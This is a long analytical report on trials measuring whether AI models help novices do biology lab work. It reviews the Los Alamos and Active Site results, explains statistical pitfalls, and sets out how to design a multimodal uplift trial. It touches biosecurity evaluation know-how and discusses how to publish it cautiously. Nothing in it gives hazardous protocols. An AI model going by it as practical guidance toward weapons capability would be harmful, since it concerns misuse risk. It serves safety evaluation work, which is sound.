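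The ten participants were Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. The task was to get *E. coli* bacteria to produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. It took three days, the organisers supplied the materials, and anyone who failed could try again.

| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
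|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed in the sample | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The gap in the first row could be due to chance. Four of the ten people finished at the first attempt, and if the model had made no difference, at least three of those four would still have been in the model group about 26% of the time. The gap also narrowed to one person after the second attempts.

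The published account of those second attempts is inconsistent. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person without the model succeeded, which would make two in all, but then give a total of three. Their table of individual results supports three, since it lists two people without the model who finished on the second attempt. One of them resumed from the second day instead of starting again.

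Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by working with them on another prompt. A novice working alone would not have had this help, so the results may overstate how useful the model would be to one. The help probably also raised the completion rate in both groups, leaving less room for a difference between them. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their results as consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

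The experiment was also narrower than the one OpenAI and Los Alamos had announced in 2024, which was to include voice, vision and experts. Instead, novices typed questions to a different model. The pilot therefore tested the use of AI in laboratory work rather than on paper, but it did not measure the effect of adding voice or vision.

### Active Site's eight-week trial

By early 2025, models were beating virologists on written troubleshooting questions. A researcher at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, joined Active Site to run a trial because nobody knew whether novices could use such models to do laboratory tasks they otherwise couldn't (METR, 2026).

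Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so some probably had a fair amount of theoretical knowledge of biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

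The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the safety classifiers that normally block some answers. They gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the study ended. All participants, including those in the internet group, had four hours of training in using models before they were randomly assigned to groups.

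The study had five tasks: pipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core" sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post on them, and could not email or message anyone. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

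The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
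| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

(The success rates for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

The last row gives very little evidence either way about whether AI helped. There were only nine successes in total, and the interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which made the trial much less sensitive than they intended. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had also been too optimistic, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks.

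#### Cell culture

The best evidence that the models helped comes from cell culture. The 14-point difference fell just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059) on a test that looked only for improvement. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, with a median of three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). This last result deserves some caution because it leaves out people who dropped out, and because Hong and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons.

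More surprisingly, over half of the internet group, who had neither a mentor nor a model, managed cell culture within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on the idea that untrained people can't do laboratory work, when the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The trial gives some support for this on one such skill. But inexperience was still a considerable obstacle. Only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though the laboratory was fully equipped and the tasks were separate exercises that didn't have to be combined into one process.

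#### Combining the tasks

Because most tasks had so few successes, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five together. Their statistical model uses results from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each one, and accounts for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model is right, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying in that range.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

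If 20 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 28 could do it with both the internet and models, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, but it is probably the best single summary of the trial. Based on this analysis, a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

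The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives some idea of what a worrying result would have looked like. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, which is well outside the range for the 2025 models. The respondents also agreed more closely about the risk after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

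People with models usually got further even when they didn't finish. Their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. More people in the model group started the tasks, and a group with more people starting a task will tend to have more people at each later step too. An analysis that counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached, gives a probability between 81% and 96% that the models helped, depending on the task.

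### Images, and why the trial can't isolate their effect

Participants had phones and could send photographs to the models, and 60% of the model group uploaded at least one image. The true share may be higher, because the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the group's model use, had no way to export uploaded files.

Hong and colleagues then checked whether people who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Heavier uploaders did about as well as everyone else, with an odds ratio of 0.95 per standard deviation increase in uploads (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). But the estimate is imprecise. Starting from the group's average success rate of 69%, the interval is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 57% to 77% for someone whose uploads were one standard deviation higher.

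Even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't show that images were useless, because participants decided for themselves when to send them. People tend to photograph things that are going wrong. Suppose 100 people have a model and half of them have trouble with their cells, with these invented results:

| | Sent photographs | Sent none |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in trouble | 24 of 40 succeeded (60%) | 5 of 10 succeeded (50%) |
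| Cells growing well | 9 of 10 succeeded (90%) | 32 of 40 succeeded (80%) |
| Everyone | 33 of 50 succeeded (66%) | 37 of 50 succeeded (74%) |

Sending photographs adds 10 points in both situations, yet the people who sent them do worse overall because most of them were already struggling. The bias could also make images look more useful than they were, if the most motivated participants took the most photographs.

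The counts also don't distinguish between types of image. A photograph of cells under a microscope could give a model information that a novice couldn't put into words, while a screenshot of a web page mostly saves typing. Hong and colleagues ran this check only for cell culture because too few people completed the later tasks.

The comparison between the two groups also can't show how much photographs helped. Nobody had a model that accepted only text, so the difference between the groups reflects the combined effect of the models' help with text and images. Photographs might account for much of the advantage in cell culture or none of it. The internet group could also use image search engines to identify unfamiliar materials and equipment from a picture, which would cover some of the simplest uses of a camera.

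#### YouTube

When asked at the end which resources had helped them, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any single AI model. This comparison may slightly understate how much the models helped, because people who used several may have split their votes. But it suggests that access to a chatbot hadn't replaced demonstrations. Hong and colleagues think watching someone do the work may teach sterile technique and what healthy cells look like better than text does.

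People who searched YouTube more also tended to do better at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.45 (0.96 to 2.18). This could be chance, or more motivated people may have watched more videos. If the videos did help, they may partly explain why so many people in the internet group succeeded.

This is better evidence of video's value for learning laboratory work than of a multimodal model's value. Both groups could use YouTube, so YouTube can't explain any difference between them.

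### Where the models' advice went wrong

Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to think that the models were helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, complains in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

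Molecular cloning was affected most. Before doing any bench work, participants had to compare the sequences of DNA pieces in a supplied collection, choose which pieces to use, and decide how to join them. The models often got sequences and materials wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

The size of this problem only became clear in November 2026, when *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported on a SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded. That made it look as though most people had failed during the lab work itself.

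But many participants had asked for several pieces of DNA, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, only 33 were using the right pieces, and only 29 of those were also using a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, whereas counting all 56 as able to succeed gives a rate of 21%. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice was a larger one.

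If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the cloning task instead of 12, compared with 14 of the 76 in the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed or avoided a model's mistakes may also have been more careful at the bench. The internet group had to make the same choices without a model and could also get them wrong, so working out how much the models' errors reduced people's success, compared with relying on the internet, would require the same count for that group.

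Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded requests. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This seems likely for cloning, though people who get correct advice may still not follow it or do the bench work properly.

Their analysis also changes what the trial suggests about text-only testing. A DNA sequence is a string of letters, so a camera would not have helped a model choose the right one. On cloning, where the model group did slightly worse than the internet group, much of the trouble came from written advice about written information. A text-only test of sequence choice, with requests worded as novices would word them, could have revealed this problem without a laboratory.

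### Novices with the same models at a computer

By contrast, participants in the study by Zhang did all their work on a computer, though they used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions from biology benchmarks, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience each worked on usually one longer computer-based problem. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

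Overall, novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and a little over 17% with models. Zhang describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. A correct answer was about 3.4 times as likely with models. The 1.42 from the laboratory trial is also a ratio of success rates, so it should be compared with 3.4 rather than 4.16.

Some of the individual results were striking. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which was higher than the experts' 22.2%. On a related test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts kept their lead on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. (The models scored 49.2% on that test without any human involvement.)

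Part of the gap between the computer and laboratory results must come from the laboratory work itself. A person who copies down a correct answer has finished a benchmark question, but in the laboratory they still have to carry out the procedure, often over several days, and notice if it goes wrong. The design of the tests also matters. SecureBio's web-search filter almost guarantees that people with only the internet will do badly on the VCT, which can make a model look far more useful by comparison. Cell culture had no such filter, and the internet has plenty of help with it.

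One of Zhang's results points in the same direction. In a long virology exercise, the organisers gave every participant the research paper that described the key method. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang suspects that providing the paper removed most of the benefit of having a model, since nobody had to search for the method. The exercise had other problems, including an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models, so this is weak evidence. If Zhang's explanation is right, models help most when useful information is hard to find, and much less when people already have a good source and need to apply it.

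Zhang's ten non-scientists also knew less biology than Active Site's volunteers, half of whom came from biological fields. Together, the two studies show that models of the same generation can help a lot with written problems but only modestly at the bench. Comparing the studies can't show how much of that difference comes from the hands-on work, or separate the benefit of sending a photograph from the effects of the many other differences between them.

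### Newer models, live video and experienced users

As of November 2026, there appears to be no published wet-lab uplift trial of 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues used new models to re-examine old conversations, but did no new laboratory work. Hong and colleagues cite earlier hands-on studies by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but describe such studies as rare and either very small or short.

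Live video is also untested in this sense. Lin and colleagues tested their mixed-reality goggles outside biology, and the camera glasses worn at Stanford and Princeton have had only early pilot tests. The abandoned first stage at Los Alamos may still be the closest anyone has come to publishing results on novices using a camera-equipped chatbot in a biology laboratory.

There also seems to be no published wet-lab trial with experienced biologists. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers, both of which their novices struggled to do. They also caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. A trained person with the manual skills might get much more from the same model, even if the novices got little.

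An experienced biologist would know which photograph to take and whether to believe the model's reply, but could often have described the problem in words instead. The model as a whole could therefore help an expert more than a beginner, even though the ability to send it images might help the expert less.

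## How should a laboratory trial of a multimodal assistant be designed?

A trial can isolate the effect of images, video and speech by randomly assigning people to three groups that do the same laboratory work with different help. The two published laboratory studies had two groups each, and neither compared a model limited to text with the same model with camera or microphone input.

| Group | Internet, including online video | Model | What people can exchange with the model |
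|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Yes | None | Nothing |
| Text | Yes | Model X | Text |
| Multimodal | Yes | Model X | Text, images, video and speech |

Subtracting the text group's success rate from the multimodal group's estimates what the extra modalities add. Comparing either group with the internet group gives uplift in the usual sense. Even organisers interested only in modality have reason to keep the internet group, because they could misread the result without it. Suppose 20% succeed with the internet alone, 12% with the text model and 20% with the multimodal one. Images and speech have added 8 percentage points, but only by making up for bad written advice, and the assistant as a whole gives no uplift.

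All three groups need access to online video, which people with and without models found helpful in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Blocking it would leave the internet group worse off than a real novice and exaggerate what the model adds. It would probably also distort the comparison between the two model groups, because the assistant could replace some of the missing demonstrations for people with a camera but not for people limited to text.

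Both model groups must use the same model, or any difference between them could come from the model instead of the modality. Romero-Severson and colleagues had this problem at Los Alamos because they changed the model and removed the camera at the same time. It could also arise by accident if a product uses a faster, weaker model for spoken questions than for typed ones. The safest arrangement is to give everyone the same study interface, instructions and safeguards, and to switch off uploads, camera and microphone for the text group.

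A trial with three groups can't show whether photographs, live video or speech made the difference. To separate the effects of images and speech, organisers could split the model users into four groups that have images, speech, both or neither. Every model user then contributes to both estimates, so this design needs fewer participants than two separate trials.

Participants can also get help that their group isn't supposed to have. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that participants who know each other may share information. In the exit survey of the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. In a three-group trial, someone in the text group could also photograph their work and show it to a chatbot at home. Study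 phones that stay in the laboratory would make this harder, and separate rooms would stop people from overhearing spoken advice.

### Novices and experienced users

If images add 15 points for novices but 1 point for experienced users, who can often describe a problem in words, a trial with equal numbers of each will report an average of 8 points, which is wrong for both groups. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately by user group and level of expertise. According to the review, well-resourced groups are likely to gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

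Organisers should randomise novices and experienced users separately and analyse them as two trials. Showing that images help one group more than the other takes about four times as many people as showing that images help on average, if the groups are the same size and the difference between the two effects is as large as the average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming such subgroups in advance, including those based on familiarity with AI, and calculating the sample size for these comparisons too.

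Ability also varies among novices. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Participants took that test at the end of the study, but giving it at the start would let organisers balance the groups and reduce noise in the comparison.

### Choosing a harmless task

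Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that a task should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. For example, participants might have to grow baker's yeast without contamination and deliver a sample with a set number of cells per millilitre.

**Safe** means that the materials are harmless and that no likely mistake could produce a hazard. Yeast easily meets the first condition, but the most likely mistake is to accidentally grow an unknown microbe instead. Containers should therefore stay sealed once anything is growing, and staff should dispose of them. An observer should be present throughout, partly because the assistant might recommend something unsafe.

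A task is **resolving** if few or none of the people without a model can finish it. If most of them can, the model has little room to improve on their results. The Los Alamos task did not meet this criterion, and growing yeast might not either. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an ordinary task harder with a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

The problems participants face could decide the result of a trial comparing text and multimodal assistants, because a photograph can reveal that a liquid is cloudy but not that a clear one is mislabelled. It would be fairer to run a pilot, see which problems arise naturally, and keep visible and invisible ones in roughly the same proportions in the trial. The task must also be hard enough to leave room for the multimodal group to do better than the text group, since that is the main comparison. But it shouldn't be so hard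 that almost nobody succeeds, because 3 successes against 1 would look like threefold uplift even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

A **representative** task resembles what the person in the assumed threat would have to do, with equipment they could plausibly have. Yeast can stand in for clean handling and judging growth by eye, but not for choosing DNA sequences, where written advice failed many of Active Site's participants. The equipment matters because ChatGPT's worst advice at Los Alamos was about particular machines, so a trial with unusual instruments could understate how much a model helps with common ones.

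In a **segmented** trial, people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. This would have helped in the Los Alamos pilot, where only four of the ten participants reached the third day on the first attempt. All four passed it, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether the model helped with that day's work. In the yeast task, staff could give everyone a healthy culture at the start of each segment.

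One segment could be calculating how far to dilute the sample, where a camera should help little. If the multimodal group also did much better than the text group on this segment, something other than the pictures, such as a more engaging interface, would probably explain part of its lead on the other segments.

**Objective** results depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion. For example, an instrument can count yeast cells, and a laboratory test can detect contamination. At Los Alamos, one person in each group finished every step but had no detectable proinsulin, and someone watching them work could easily have missed that. The people assessing the samples also shouldn't know which group each one came from. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators collect coded samples and shuffle the two groups' samples together before anyone tested them.

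OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested what GPT-5 could suggest to scientists, not what novices could do with it, but its methods are still relevant. OpenAI chose a harmless system partly because it had a clear measure of success and each round took only one or two days. The first screen measured each variation once, and many of the best eight showed smaller effects when retested. A trial with a pass mark should therefore measure each sample more than once.

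### What to record

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording which medium people use to interact with a multimodal model and, where possible, their prompts. For every request, the log should include the time, the modality, any image, audio or video, the model's reply and what the user did next. Organisers need to check beforehand that their software can save all this, because Hong and colleagues couldn't retrieve the images people sent to Claude.

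Experts who don't know whether the attempt succeeded can then work out where each failed request went wrong.

| What went wrong | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| The picture didn't show the cause | An expert can't find it in the picture either |
| The model misread the picture | An expert finds the cause, but the reply describes something else |
| The model read the picture correctly but gave bad advice | The description is right and the recommendation is wrong |
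| The user didn't follow good advice | The next actions differ from the reply |
| The user followed good advice but still failed | The actions match the reply, but the sample fails |

Better models would reduce misreadings, and better instructions to users would reduce uninformative pictures. The failures in the last row come closest to showing a lack of manual skill, though a log cannot establish it.

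Experts can't review every prompt. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which comes to about 65,000 for 77 people over 37 sessions. Two experts could independently classify a random sample, plus every prompt sent in the hour before a failed step.

A fixed camera above each bench in all three groups would record what people in the text group could have shown the model. Evaluators could later give the model both the typed question and the picture from that moment, so the paired test on models alone would use real questions from novices. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose finding exactly where help occurs in large trials, then building simulated text, audio and video tests of those moments for later models. The recordings would also be useful for this plan.

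### How many people?

Hong and colleagues based their sample size on pilot simulations, which predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the actual trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the model group completed the tasks.

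Their assumptions about the separate tasks were close for cell culture but much too high for molecular cloning. They had assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, and 55.3% did. For molecular cloning, they had assumed success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, the largest gain they assumed for any core task, but the actual rates were 18.4% and 15.6%. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials in future.

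The usual formula for comparing two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 20% against 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196.

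| Lower rate | Higher rate | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | about 66 |
| 10% | 20% | about 196 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 7% | 10% | about 1,350 |

The number of participants needed grows quickly as the expected difference between groups shrinks, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. The gain from adding images is likely to be smaller than the gain from having a model at all, so the comparison between the text and multimodal groups will probably need the most people. If the budget is tight, the internet group can be smaller than the other two.

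Organisers should choose one main comparison in advance, since testing several raises the chance of a false positive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for *p* < 0.005 for novel causal claims about AI, which would raise the required sample size from 196 to about 333.

#### Counting steps

Most people in a hard trial fail, and counting only who finished treats someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started. Recording how many steps each person completed captures that difference. For example, if a task has five steps, and people who reach a step pass it 60% of the time with the text model and 65% of the time with the multimodal one, about 8% would finish with the text model and 12% with the multimodal one.

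| What the organisers count | Text | Multimodal | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who pass all five steps in a row | 7.8% | 11.6% | about 930 |
| Average steps passed before the first failure | 1.38 | 1.64 | about 630 |
| Average steps passed when everyone attempts all five | 3.0 | 3.25 | about 290 |

The last row is possible only with a segmented task, and it needs less than a third as many people as the first. These figures assume that people who pass one step are no more likely than others to pass another. In practice, some people are better at every step. If the correlation between steps were 0.3, the number of people needed would rise from 290 to about 650.

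Steps completed are also a less direct measure of danger than a finished product. Someone who gets one step further without finishing still has no product, so a trial should also report completion, even if the estimate is imprecise. Hong and colleagues registered one intermediate milestone per task in advance, but these milestones came fairly late and missed much of the early progress. Registering steps spread evenly through each task would remove the need to construct a finer scale after the trial.

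### Training people to use images

Many people with access to models in the trial by Hong and colleagues sent no photographs, despite their training. Such low use makes an effect much harder to detect. Suppose photographs would raise success from 10% to 20% for people who send them, but only 60% of the multimodal group does so. The group's success rate would then be about 16%, and detecting the difference from 10% would take about 490 people per group instead of 196. Dropping the people who never sent a photograph would make the groups no longer comparable, so the main analysis has to include everyone in the group to which they were assigned.

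A better solution is to train all participants before randomisation, so that the groups differ only in the tools they receive. Participants could practise photographing harmless objects, checking that the important part is in view, asking the model what it sees, and setting up a camera for live video. The exercises shouldn't resemble the trial's task.

More training makes the trial less representative of casual users and more representative of determined people who would take the time to learn. Determined people seem the better group to study for biosecurity, provided the researchers report how much training participants had. Requiring participants to send photographs would go too far, because the trial would then measure the effect of having to send them rather than of being able to.

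### Description or hypothesis tests?

The two teams that ran laboratory studies disagree about what such a study is for. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that seeking statistical power or formally testing a hypothesis "does not make sense for uplift studies". Their reasons are that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather keep detailed records of what people did and where they went wrong, and give observations of behaviour the same weight as the numbers. They also say that regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

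As a rule of thumb, they also suggest a sample size of at least 1 divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the rule gives a group of at least 100, because even help that works 1% of the time matters for someone so persistent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure a 1% chance of ending the effort, that person eventually succeeds about half the time. But a group of 100 making one attempt each has only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and about 300 participants would be needed to raise that chance to 95%.

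Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their analysis plan before anyone saw the results by group. Registration prevents researchers from choosing a measure afterwards because it favours their view. An independent statistician assigned people to groups at random.

The Los Alamos team has a point that such studies can reveal problems a table of pass rates would hide. Its observers noticed the imaginary red button and the badly placed cameras. In the larger trial, the registered main outcome was nearly uninformative, but later study of transcripts and notebooks explained much of the failure at cloning.

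Because participants differ, a trial should randomise more of them rather than give up on comparison. If five volunteers with a model do better, the model may have helped or they may have been more careful, and description alone cannot show which. Developers probably also need a yes-or-no answer from the trial, because their capability thresholds require one.

A three-group trial could show whether images helped and suggest why. To measure any benefit, the organisers would register one comparison and report the size and uncertainty of the difference, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends, rather than only whether it was "significant". They would plan the observations just as carefully, with at least two observers independently taking notes that could help explain the result.

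### Changing models and cost

Hong and colleagues made their trial more realistic by adding new models such as GPT-5 partway through, but their result therefore covers a changing mix of models. In a three-group trial, a midway update that improved only image reading would affect just one of the two model groups. Organisers should keep the same model version throughout or, if they can't, change it for both groups on the same day and report results from before and after the change.

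A model fixed for the trial will be old by the time the results appear. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems that keep track of versions among practitioners' emerging solutions. With these, a second team could repeat a trial on a newer model without designing it from scratch. Running the logged requests through newer models would take even less work, but it can't show how people would have responded to the new answers.

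Cost limits how large and how long a trial can be. The 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were paid by the hour and attended about 37 four-hour sessions each, or roughly 22,600 hours in total. Three groups of 196 would need about 87,000 hours on the same schedule, or about 23,500 if they did a single short task lasting ten sessions, which is close to what Active Site has already managed. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that laboratory trials aren't viable for every new model and suggest that a consortium run a few large ones.

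### Ethical review and publication

Institutional review boards, which protect research participants, approved both laboratory studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal review even where the law doesn't require it. A multimodal trial gives a board more to consider, since cameras and microphones may record faces, voices and passers-by. Payment also needs care. McCaslin and colleagues point out that incentives can strongly affect performance, but a bonus for success can tempt people to break the rules.

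Participants may leave with new skills, so the tasks should be harmless both individually and in combination. Hong and colleagues chose materials that did not fit together biologically. Their advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper.

The results most useful to other evaluators may also be the most useful to an attacker. Researchers can safely publish the trial's registered plan, success rates for each group, intervals, analysis code and the frequency of each type of error. They should be more cautious about publishing full transcripts, the photographs that produced the best advice, and any account of which prompts got people past a particular obstacle. This more sensitive material includes much of the rich description the Los Alamos team wants.

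Withholding the records makes the conclusions harder to check. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats independent verification and data sharing as separate levels of openness. An outside team could therefore inspect the records under secure conditions, rerun the analysis and publish only whether it reached the same results.

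## What can be concluded from a test that used only text?

Developers mostly base decisions about safeguards on written tests, not laboratory trials. A worrying result from a text-only test can justify stronger safeguards, but a reassuring one is harder to rely on because the model might still help someone who sends it photographs.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 200 would give beginners serious uplift, so each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. Evaluators give them all a text-only test that wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models. It detects only 60% of the dangerous ones, because some of those help mainly by interpreting users' photos.

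The test flags 120 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 60% chance of being dangerous. Of the 800 models it doesn't flag, 80 (10%) are dangerous.

Now suppose the evaluators add images and the test detects 90% of the dangerous models. A flagged model then has a 69% chance of being dangerous. Only 20 of the 740 models with a clean result are dangerous, or about 3%. In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before testing, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that remains after a clean result is

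*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

After a worrying result, the chance that a model is dangerous is similar whether or not the test includes images (60% or 69%), but adding images cuts the risk that remains after a clean result by more than two-thirds. A developer that applies safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5% could act on a worrying text-only result, but could not use a clean one to clear a model.

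Running more written tests helps only up to a point, because they may all miss the same models. If 60 of the 200 dangerous models are dangerous only when users can send pictures, written tests could catch the other 140 and still miss those 60. Assuming the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, those 60 would make up about 8% of the 780 models that passed.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If the chance that the model is dangerous were 50% before testing, which may be more realistic for a very capable model, it would still be 31% after a clean result from the original text-only test.

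### Weak evidence of danger, but not of safety

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations that eight AI companies had published. Anthropic had just applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training develop weapons. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests made the risk plausible and gave no good grounds for dismissing it.

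These two conclusions are compatible because the decision to apply safeguards depends on which mistake would be worse, as well as on the evidence that the model is dangerous. A company might reasonably apply them even if the chance of contributing to a catastrophe were only 20%.

Ho and Berg called the evidence weak for several reasons. Models had reached or passed expert scores on most of the public benchmarks, so those tests could no longer distinguish somewhat capable models from very capable ones. Some questions asked models to find errors that the test writers had added to published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test was considerably more informative. For many other tests, the companies published so little detail that outsiders had to trust the results, and Ho and Berg pointed out that companies have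 an incentive to test too little.

Sceptics go further and argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how much a model helps a real person. In the worked example, this would mean a false-alarm rate much higher than 10%. The table shows the results for a rate of 50%, again starting from a 20% chance of danger.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after a worrying result | Chance of danger after a clean result |
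|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |

In the third row, a bad result raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 31%, while a clean one lowers it to 5%. These figures are close to Ho and Berg's view that a low benchmark score is good evidence of low risk but a high score is ambiguous. They seem to contradict the idea that clean text-only results offer little reassurance.

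When a text-only trial finds that a model doesn't help people, that is weaker evidence about what would happen with images than a low score on a well-written text-only benchmark, even though trials are better evidence in most other ways. In a benchmark, an expert has usually described the situation fully in words. A model that can't explain a failed experiment from that description probably couldn't explain it from a photograph either. In a trial, the model may be capable of giving the right answer but never give it because the participants can't describe their problem, and letting them share images might fix that.

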